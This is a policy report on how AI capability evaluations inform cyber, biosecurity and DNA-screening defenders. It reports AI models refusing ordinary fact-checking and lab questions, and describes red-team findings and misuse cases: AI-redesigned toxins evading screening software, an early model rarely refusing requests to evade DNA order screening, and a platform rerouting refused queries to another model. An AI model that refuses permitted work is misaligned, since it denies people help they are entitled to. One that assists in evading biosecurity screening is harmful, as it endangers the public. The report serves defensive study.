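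Diverting ambulances works only if the neighbouring hospitals are running. Suppose three hospitals each treat 60 emergency patients a day and can each take 30 more. If an attack closes one, the other two can absorb its patients. If it closes two that share a records supplier, 120 patients need a place and the third hospital has room for 30. A regional health authority should therefore find out which hospitals share suppliers, even if each hospital's own security looks adequate.

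The hospital can automatically isolate a computer in the billing office much as a bank would, but it should not let software cut off a device that is treating a patient, because no reasonable estimate of *C* covers that case. It can put medical devices in their own section of the network and block traffic at the edge of that section. The devices keep working, but nurses may have to carry results by hand and enter doses themselves. A ward that has never practised this will be slow and may make mistakes.

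### Specific controls and general advice

A control for a particular sector should include advice that would be wrong or pointless in another sector. Much of the official advice is general by that standard.

| Document | Evidence behind it | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI alert on ARTEX, 13 November | Attacks in ten sectors | Identify and limit ARTEX activity, especially on internet-facing and supplier systems | No |
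| FBI warning, 5 December | Attacks since October | Contain intrusions automatically, use short-lived machine credentials, require human approval for risky actions | No |
| Joint US advisory on Siemens controllers | Attackers' use of AI-written scripts | Take controllers off the internet and update them promptly | No |
| Dragos' report on Monterrey | One investigated intrusion | Apply the five SANS controls | No |

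The advisory on Siemens controllers is the most specific of the official documents. The energy and environment departments issued it together with the NSA, the FBI and CISA, according to PC Gamer's *'This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat'*. It names a product line and describes how attackers disguise their scripts as monitoring tools, so a plant engineer knows what to look for. According to TechRadar, its two main instructions are to take controllers off the internet and to install updates as soon as they appear. A water company can usually follow the first straight away, but the second does not account for the cost of stopping the plant.

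All four documents are based on real attacks. In April, Ofcom instead relied on a test, passing AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview on to operators of essential services. Real attacks are more persuasive to a board, but they come later than test results. The Cooling Tower completions could have prompted water companies to test their network crossings months before the FBI's warning.

Much of the FBI's December advice would suit any organisation. For example, it recommends listing everything connected to the internet, restricting administrators' login pages, and fixing weaknesses that lead to critical systems before others with higher severity scores. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme includes some of the same measures. It also expects organisations to install critical updates within 14 days, which is reasonable for office computers but often impossible for a turbine controller. Only a few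 controls in this section are specific to a sector, including running pumps by hand, working from paper on a ward, keeping devices attached to patients out of automatic isolation, and limiting the payments an assistant can make.

Binding duties come mostly from older laws and standards. American health privacy rules require hospitals to plan for data backup and emergency operation. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and test their resilience. Mandatory security standards for North American power grid operators cover remote access. A security manager who wants money for a manual-operation drill or a supplier review may find it more persuasive to cite one of these duties than an FBI recommendation, because regulators can enforce the duties.

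The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at the wider problem in November. Experts consulted for its report *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reached the same conclusion. Without such criteria, regulators would struggle to write a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a certain score.

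GAO offers policymakers 16 options, including harmonised requirements and better use of basic practices. None of the options has a sector in its heading. Harmonisation would help a company that has to report the same breach to several regulators in different formats, but it could do harm if it led to a single patching deadline for banks and power stations. Another reason for common arrangements, from Mittelsteadt and colleagues, is that AI agents may attack many sectors at once while warnings stay within each one. Regulators could share one alert format and one set of basic controls, and leave deadlines and exceptions to each sector.

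An organisation can follow both the FBI's call for automatic containment and GAO's option of requiring human authorisation for consequential security actions that an AI initiates, although the two seem to conflict. A fixed rule, written and tested in advance, would close a connection, and a person would have to approve anything an AI system proposes beyond that.

### One finding in three sectors

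AISI found that a model can move through a weakly defended network on its own, and this finding applies to all three sectors. Each sector can respond by dividing its network, but they differ in where the boundary goes, who is responsible for it and which exceptions are permitted. The exceptions need particular care, because staff under pressure will make their own if nobody has written any. The table is one possible starting point.

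| Sector | Control | Owner | Evidence that it is in place | Exception rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and power | One monitored crossing between the office and control networks | Plant operations manager | During a planned shutdown, a tester in the office network fails to reach any controller. Staff run the plant by hand for a full shift once a year. | A supplier may connect directly for a named job while an operator watches. The connection closes when the job ends. |
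| Finance | Payment systems that office computers and suppliers cannot reach directly, with automatic cancellation of suspicious credentials | Head of payments | A tester with a supplier's login fails to reach the payment system. A planted credential stops working within a minute of a test alarm. | Two authorised people may keep an account active for up to four hours if cancelling it would stop payments due that day. They limit its permissions and watch its use. |
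| Healthcare | A separate network section for medical devices, with automatic blocking at its edge | Head of clinical engineering | On a copy of the network, a tester at a reception computer fails to reach any pump or scanner. Each ward practises a shift on paper every year. | Software never isolates a device in use on a patient. A senior clinician and the security lead decide together, and review any device without a patch every six months. |

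## What biological capability tests tell biosecurity defenders

Nobody can test biological defences by staging a real attack, as a hospital can with its computer network, so researchers test AI models on harmless substitutes and on separate parts of the work an attack would involve. The results could be useful to companies that make DNA to order, contract laboratories that run experiments for customers, health agencies, and biosafety officers, who oversee the handling of microbes at a hospital or university.

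### From exam questions to laboratory work

Most biological tests give a model written questions. Some test factual knowledge, while harder ones describe a failed experiment and require the model to say what to change. Agentic tests give the model a longer computer task, such as planning a study or rebuilding published research software. The most expensive tests are uplift studies with beginners in a real laboratory.

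The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, is a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the full test's 279 questions require an image, so a text-only model can attempt the other 107.

Human experts scored only about 21.6% on the full test, probably partly because each question offers several statements and asks for every correct one. If each question has five statements and earns credit only when all five choices are right, an expert who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time gets about 24% of the questions right (0.75⁵).

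Models have since moved far ahead of that baseline. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The model did equally well on a newer version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, so shortcuts probably don't explain its score. It did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability. The scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge, not what the public can get from it.

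A DNA company cannot tell from a score of 61% whether a customer with a model can do anything they could not do last year. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* tries to get closer to daily laboratory work. Its 100 tasks use raw experimental data, because the images in published papers are often clearer than what people see at the bench. Another approach is to give the tests to people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten beginners from non-scientific backgrounds for written tests and 47 with scientific training and programming experience for computer-based work. Such tests can show whether a beginner can get a good answer from a model, but not whether they can then carry it out by hand.

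### Beginners at the bench

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of that last step in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that model producing a virus, using a harmless one. The trial randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions.

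| Result | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the team pooled all the tasks, its best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

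CSIS compared this trial with the study in which a model multiplied beginners' odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7. The two results are compatible. For example, if 20% of beginners can write a feasible protocol with a search engine, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises that to 54%. If one in ten people with a feasible protocol can carry it out, 2% of the search engine group would succeed, compared with 5.4% of the model group. With 75 people in each group, that is one or two successes against four, a difference that chance could easily produce.

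Written tests also overstate how useful models are to beginners. Experts write the questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice was partly to blame for the result. Many people had taken the result as evidence that beginners were held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any bench work. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original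 analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but many people had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had received good advice and 41% had still succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose badly may also be less skilled at lab work. Still, better advice alone might have nearly doubled completion of that task. The SecureBio and RAND team found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A health agency should therefore treat the trial as evidence about mid-2025 models, and as weak evidence about current ones.

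SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also dispute that attackers' inexperience protects anyone. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be much harder for beginners. But few people in either group completed the core tasks, even though they were given equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

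Machines may eventually take over some of the hands-on lab work. Researchers in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that people still built the lab, stocked it and fixed its breakdowns, and that its demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. The project shows that a person who requests an experiment may no longer need the skill to perform it, but it doesn't show that beginners can do dangerous work.

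Trained teams face different limits. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers had AI models design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. To get those 16, the experts still needed specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and a great deal of laboratory screening.

### Release decisions and access rules

As with cyber tests, AI companies use most of these results to decide how to release their own models. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological capability, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for each. Both models in that release, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, rate High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" with an alert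 threshold below each, so the company can respond before a model reaches the level.

Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training with known biological or chemical weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the company's tests therefore focus on whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. This focus makes sense for deciding on safeguards, but it gives the company less reason to repeat trials with beginners, which would be more useful to synthesis companies and health agencies than another expert test.

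Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also relied less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on regular risk reports, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card. This could help outsiders because the reports can include which barriers remain, not just that a model crossed a threshold.

The safeguards take several forms. Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 blocks high-risk biology requests and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and is available only to a few trusted partners. When a filter stops a request to Fable 5, the system visibly switches the user to an older model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI uses trust-based access for its specialised biology model, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

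A test result can lead to a fix quickly when the company that receives it controls the model. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and found that, with the outer filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA order screening. SecureBio reported this on 30 October. By 6 November OpenAI had supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests, and it released the model on 17 November. The outer filters had blocked every such request throughout, so the fix added a second layer of protection in case someone gets round the filters.

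These safeguards can also hinder defenders. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, which announced his review of biosecurity tests, Turner (2026) mentioned that nearly every model he tried had refused to help fact-check it. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused an ordinary question about preparing clinical samples, while four downloadable models answered it, two of them better than Anthropic's previous model. Answering one harmless question doesn't show that those models would help with a dangerous one. Because leading models may refuse even harmless questions, a public health laboratory that expects to use one during an outbreak should arrange trusted access beforehand.

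### Misuse by working scientists

Unlike the beginners at Active Site, the users in all five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes. They worked in countries where Anthropic offers no service and disguised their location to reach its models. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

In the first case, a filter blocked a May request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. When Claude refused a question, the platform's developers sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

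In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judges that the weaker ones gave limited, mostly clerical help. In the third case, a customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

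The other two researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. The filters did not stop these researchers because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep beginners away from known weapons. One of the two told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The count gives some sense of scale, but it can't be used to estimate a rate of misuse because the company could examine only activity it had connected to those institutions.

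Bench skill is no barrier for these users, who have laboratories, colleagues and often the organisms. A biosafety officer who relies on the Active Site result would prepare for the wrong people, because a trained insider can use a model to do faster what they could already do. The cases also make polished paperwork less informative. Suppose a funder used to see a convincing plan from 90% of genuine applicants and 10% of those with something to hide. A convincing plan then multiplied the odds that an applicant was genuine by nine. If models let 90% of both groups write one, a convincing plan no longer changes those odds, and the funder has to check the institution, the people and the materials instead.

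### What reaches people outside the AI companies

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts as the groups with which the institute shares findings day to day. It does not mention synthesis companies, contract laboratories or health agencies. These organisations can read the public report, and national security officials may pass on warnings, but a biosafety officer has no obvious place to ask what a result means for her laboratory.

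CSIS argues that biology needs something like GOLD EAGLE, the American clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. A biological version would be harder to run. A software maker can patch a flaw in its own product, but no single organization is responsible for responding to a finding that models have become better at planning experiments. A synthesis company might check customers more closely, while a health agency might improve its monitoring, and each would need a different explanation of the same result.

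Better know-how among attackers raises the value of physical checks, because an attacker must complete every step to succeed. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who want to cause harm, 20% can form a workable plan, 50% of those can get the materials, and 1% of those can do the laboratory work. On average, one succeeds, and a customer check that halves access to materials prevents half a success. If models triple the share with a workable plan, three succeed without the check, and the same check prevents one and a half. A check that was too expensive before may now be worth its cost, even though it is no better at limiting access.

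The table sets out what each group could reasonably do with the current evidence.

| Defender | If models supply know-how | If hands-on skill is still the limit | Evidence that should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis company | Stop treating a well-informed order as a sign of a trained buyer, and verify who the customer is | Look closely at requests to send finished material to an unfamiliar laboratory | Beginners with a model reliably choose suitable materials |
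| Contract or automated laboratory | Ask who wants the experiment and why, including when an agent places the request | Recognise that it can supply the skill a customer lacks | Customers can order complex work that no person reviews |
| Biosafety officer | Control access to stocks and equipment, and check that records match the approved project | Give trained insiders more attention than untrained outsiders | A new bench trial shows that beginners finish more often |
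| Health agency | Invest in monitoring that detects an outbreak whatever its origin | Write the assumption into the response plan, with its date and source | A result contradicts the assumption, or the models behind it are a year old |

The two middle columns can both apply, since the SecureBio and RAND analysis found failures in planning and at the bench. A health agency's plan might state, "We assume that few untrained people could complete this work, based on a trial of mid-2025 models." A reviewer can then see how old the assumption is. Without such a sentence, the agency may keep relying on the difficulty of the work after untrained people have become able to complete it.

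### Secrecy and vague warnings

Developers have a good reason to keep some biological results confidential. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would provide sensitive ideas about biological threats. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's explanation that specific findings could draw attention to harmful insights. OpenAI published only the experts' verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". A list of the ideas they tried would have been useful to an attacker, and most hospitals could not have acted on it.

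But a biosafety officer cannot tell from a High rating alone whether to restrict access to freezers, supervise new staff or question suppliers. Some results also lack a standard for concern. In its card, OpenAI describes a simulation in which the model ran several weeks of laboratory work without human steering, and says it has not yet set a level at which such help would be worrying. The public record may also look more reassuring than the full one, because a company can safely publish the news that a model did badly but has more reason to withhold a dangerous success.

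Much of the information defenders need is not hazardous. A company could publish the type of user, the stage of work, the comparison group and the remaining barriers, while leaving out the organism and the method. A finding such as "Beginners chose suitable materials twice as often with the model, but finished the bench work no more often" would help a synthesis company without giving an attacker instructions. Active Site published far more detail than that after a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had assessed the risks and approved it.

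Details too dangerous to publish could go to a few vetted people at synthesis companies and health agencies, who would turn them into specific advice. This arrangement needs a set date for reviewing whether the details should stay secret. A biological finding may never have a patch to prompt its publication, so without that review it could stay secret long after every capable model has made it obvious.

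## Updating DNA synthesis screening after AI red-team tests

One biological test result led to a patch. In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers found in a computer-based test that AI design tools could rewrite a toxin so that the software DNA companies use to check orders no longer recognised it. By the end of 2024, the software's makers had fixed most of the problem.

### How a company screens an order

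A laboratory that needs a gene can order it online from a company such as Twist Bioscience or Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), which makes the DNA and ships it within days. In synthesis screening, the company checks the order and the customer for signs of danger before making the DNA. Tessa Alexanian, then at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), explained on a Microsoft Research podcast that this is a good point to intervene because a biological design can't harm anyone until somebody makes it into physical material.

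Software first compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two comparisons, one of the DNA and one of the protein it codes for. The protein comparison is necessary because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein.

The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine and whether the stated purpose makes sense. If the software flags an order, an expert reviews it alongside this information and may ask the customer to explain. A vaccine laboratory that orders part of an influenza gene may well trigger an alert, but it usually has a good reason. If a new customer with no laboratory address places the same order, the company should refuse it and probably report it to the authorities.

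Government lists of dangerous agents name organisms and toxins but not the exact sequences that software should look for. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of more than 40 companies and organisations, has therefore compiled a shared database. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that in 2025 the IGSC set up a separate consortium to agree on which sequences screening should catch.

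A company can set its software to flag weaker resemblances, but its staff will then have more orders to review. If it receives 100,000 orders a month and the software flags 1% of the harmless ones, those 1,000 reviews take 500 hours at half an hour each, which is full-time work for about three experts. If a looser setting flags 3%, the company needs more than nine, and nearly all the extra reviews delay scientists who have done nothing wrong.

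### Why similarity matching can miss a redesigned protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. The order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Proteins that do the same job in related organisms usually have similar chains, so a close match to a known toxin is a good warning sign.

AI design tools weaken that link because they can propose a chain that should fold into almost the same shape but shares few of the original amino acids. The Microsoft team compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. Software that searches for the original words will find too few of them, even if the meaning is the same.

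The database cannot include every possible paraphrase. An average protein has about 300 amino acids, and there are 20³⁰⁰ possible chains of that length, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Screening software therefore has to recognise variants that are not in the database.

### From the first finding to the patch

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity when he asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available tools could disguise a known toxin in this way. Wittmann generated thousands of digital versions of ricin, a plant toxin. Twist and IDT agreed to test them, and neither company's screening software detected them.

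Instead of publishing the result, Horvitz and Wittmann told a few trusted contacts, some of them in government, and asked Microsoft's security staff how to handle an unknown flaw. The staff pointed them to the computer emergency response team model, in which a small group coordinates the fix before the public hears of the problem. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, helped decide whom to tell. The group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include.

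| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann write up the ricin test and notify Twist, IDT and a few others |
| 2023–2024 | A larger team tests four screening tools on redesigned versions of proteins of concern, and the tools' makers write patches |
| December 2024 | The team releases a preprint with the results after patching |
| October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study |
| July 2026 | The team publishes a test of the patched tools on short fragments |

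Eric Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates the first report to 27 October 2023, about 14 months before the preprint. That would be slow for a browser bug, but the team had to find the affected companies, agree on secrecy and build a test that worked with all four tools.

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that some of the screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences at first. After the patches, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that looked most likely to work. The same group's published study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), also reports that the patches greatly improved detection of those variants.

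An average over four tools can hide a weak one. If three tools each catch 99% and a fourth catches 91%, the average is also 97%. A DNA company is protected only by the tool it uses, so it should ask the maker for that tool's own result. It also has to install the patch. The team shared the patches with organisations around the world, but this does nothing about companies that don't screen at all.

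### A predicted shape is not a working protein

The 97% covers only variants that the team classed as more likely to work, based on two computer measures. One compared each variant's predicted shape with the shape of the natural protein. The other was the prediction program's confidence score for that shape. A variant can score well on both and still not work as a toxin.

Because of this uncertainty, the number of dangerous designs missed could be lower or higher than the 97% detection rate implies. Out of 1,000 variants in the "more likely" group, the average tool misses 30. If only one in ten of those would work, three dangerous designs get through. But some variants that the team classed as less likely to work might also be dangerous, and the 97% doesn't count them.

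Only laboratory work can settle how many variants function. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues used harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Their results suggest that the design tools they tried may not be good enough to change a protein so that it evades updated screening software but still works.

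That is reassuring about the missed 3%, since the variants that look least like the original are also the most likely to have stopped working. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a harmless stand-in may tolerate changes better or worse than a particular toxin does, and the 2025 experiment does not cover design tools released since.

### Testing the patched tools on fragments

Customers can also order a gene in short pieces and join them later, as many do for ordinary research. Shorter pieces give the screening software less to match, since 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) code for 66 amino acids and 50 code for only about 16.

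In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the patched tools still worked on fragments. They cut 5,505 sequences of redesigned proteins of concern and their natural originals into overlapping fragments of eight lengths, from 200 nucleotides down to 25, which produced about 700,000 fragments. They also cut up 1,036 harmless sequences, which produced about 170,000 fragments that the tools should pass.

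They scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of mistake:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly, *FP* is the number of false alarms, and *FN* is the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

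Two of the four tools performed about as well on fragments as on whole sequences, down to roughly 50 nucleotides. The third missed more dangerous ones as the fragments got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better, but scores across the tools still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 at 50 nucleotides. With this mix of sequences, a tool that correctly classified 94% of both the dangerous and the harmless sequences would score 0.8, and one that correctly classified 81% of each would score 0.5.

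That is a large difference for a DNA company, but the public results don't help it choose a tool, because they list the tools only by number. All four had already shown that they could detect fragments of natural sequences at 50 nucleotides or shorter, so a company that chose its software based on that older test could have bought a tool that was worse at detecting redesigned proteins.

The test results also depend on the scoring rule. Wittmann and colleagues counted a sequence as caught if the tool flagged any one of its fragments. A gene of 900 nucleotides makes 35 overlapping fragments of 50 nucleotides. If a tool had a 10% chance of flagging each fragment of a dangerous gene, independently of the others, it would catch the gene 97% of the time. Under the same assumption, a tool with a 1% false-alarm rate per fragment would flag 30% of harmless genes of that length. The rule makes sense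 for a company that sees the whole order, but less sense when a buyer splits an order among several companies and each sees a few pieces.

Another limit is that Wittmann and colleagues used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length. The test shows that cutting up a recognisable sequence doesn't hide it well, but not how the tools handle pieces of sequences they missed at full length.

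The less a fragment resembled the natural protein, the less often the tools detected it, and each tool began to fail at a different point. Wittmann and colleagues judge that current design tools largely cannot produce working proteins different enough to evade all similarity-based screening. If that changes, patching similarity-based software again won't be enough.

The proposed replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because physics and chemistry allow only a small fraction of the vast number of possible proteins to function. Development would start with toxins, whose harmful function is easiest to define. Wittmann and colleagues report that early work has begun but no such tool is ready for use. They also doubt that a 50-nucleotide fragment always contains enough information for a prediction. If it doesn't, a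 company would have to look at the rest of the order and the customer.

### Who may see the data

The redesigned sequences would help anyone trying to improve a screening tool or get past one. Wittmann and colleagues therefore keep the hazardous data out of their public papers, and researchers who want it apply to IBBIS, a non-profit organisation in Geneva. The papers still describe the test method and overall results, so a DNA company can learn that the problem exists and that a patch helps without seeing the sequences.

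This arrangement gives up a good deal of openness. Without permission from IBBIS, a reader can't recalculate the 97%, check whether the harmless sequences were a fair comparison, or look for a pattern in the misses. In most fields, a sceptical graduate student could do all three in an afternoon. If IBBIS refuses access, nobody outside will know what those checks would have shown.

IBBIS is also not neutral. Its staff co-wrote the studies, and *Closing the implementation gap* notes that IBBIS provides free screening software called the Common Mechanism, so a company with a rival tool has to ask a competitor for test data. There is no sign that IBBIS has misused this position, but the arrangement would be easier to trust if an outside panel heard appeals and IBBIS published how many requests it grants and refuses.

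Withholding the files hardly delays an expert with the right tools, who by the group's own reasoning could repeat the first experiment within hours. It does more to hinder people who could use a finished list but could not produce one. The number of such people may shrink as AI models get better at running scientific software.

### Checking companies from outside

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who make or use the tools, but a shared test set lets others check the tools too. NIST has developed one for basic sequence screening, and EBRC (2025), an American association of engineering biologists, told the government that outside assessment should begin with that set. IBBIS, MITRE and the screening organisation SecureDNA were preparing to run such assessments.

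With a test set, testers can check every screening tool in the same way and rerun the test at little cost. But a developer that has seen the sequences can adjust its software to pass, so the tester should keep some of them secret and replace those regularly. A test set also examines only the software, so it can't show whether tired reviewers approve orders without checking them properly or whether the sales team exempts long-standing customers from checks.

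Blind test orders check the whole process. A tester places an order that looks ordinary, usually with the authorities' knowledge, and sees whether it arrives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recounts an early warning from 2006, when a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that most of the companies they tested had shipped disguised pieces of a dangerous virus.

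Companies can reasonably respond to results like these that a delivered order is not always a failure, because a company may recognise a sequence and still ship it to a customer it has good reason to trust. If the testers order through a respectable biosecurity organisation, the customer check may have worked as intended. This explanation would be more convincing if the company could show a record of the alert and of someone's decision to approve the order. Without that record, the most likely explanation is that the software did not flag the sequence.

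Blind testing also requires many test orders. A company that misses one dangerous order in ten has a 35% chance of catching all of ten test orders, so a perfect score on ten is weak evidence of reliable screening. With thirty orders, that chance falls to 4%.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose those suppliers would all stop a particular dangerous order and the other 10% would ship it. A buyer who picks one supplier at random has a 10% chance of getting the order. With five tries and no consequences for a refusal, the chance rises to 41%. If the first refusal leads to a report and an investigation, the chance stays close to 10%. Reporting refused orders may therefore prevent more harm than raising the share of suppliers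 that pass the tests by a few percentage points.

Monrad and colleagues want bad actors to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Naming the companies that fail a blind test would put useful pressure on them, but it would also show bad actors where to order. A tester can instead tell the company privately first, as researchers do with software flaws, and publish only the industry's overall pass rate.

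### Law and standards in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It replaced a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that President Trump had ordered a revision in May 2025, due within 90 days. The new policy came 15 months after that deadline.

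Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software or a service that NIST has verified, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules take full effect in October 2027. A hospital whose researchers have federal grants should check its suppliers before then, because one researcher's violation can cost the whole institution federal funding for up to five years.

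The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that these machines can bypass sequence screening, customer checks and monitoring across multiple orders. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of the policy, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this rule does not cover many machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to.

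Esvelt, in the same report, welcomed the policy but objected that it leaves out fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides and customers without federal money. Leaving out those customers is a large gap, since privately funded work makes up an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. A supplier that serves customers with and without federal money may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

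CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says that the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Universities need such a list to obey the rule, but it has the same drawback as publishing blind test failures, because anyone can see which suppliers are missing from it. A law that covered the whole market would mostly solve this problem.

Bills in both chambers of Congress would go further. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, describes one that would subject suppliers to audits and red-team tests and fine companies up to $750,000. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the bills and apply the result to every supplier.

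| Where | Main document | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody by law, though it addresses all suppliers and users |
| European Union | Biotech Act, with a common screening framework still under discussion | Depends on the final rules |
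| International | ISO 20688-2, a 2024 standard for making synthetic genes | Companies that adopt it or whose customers demand it |

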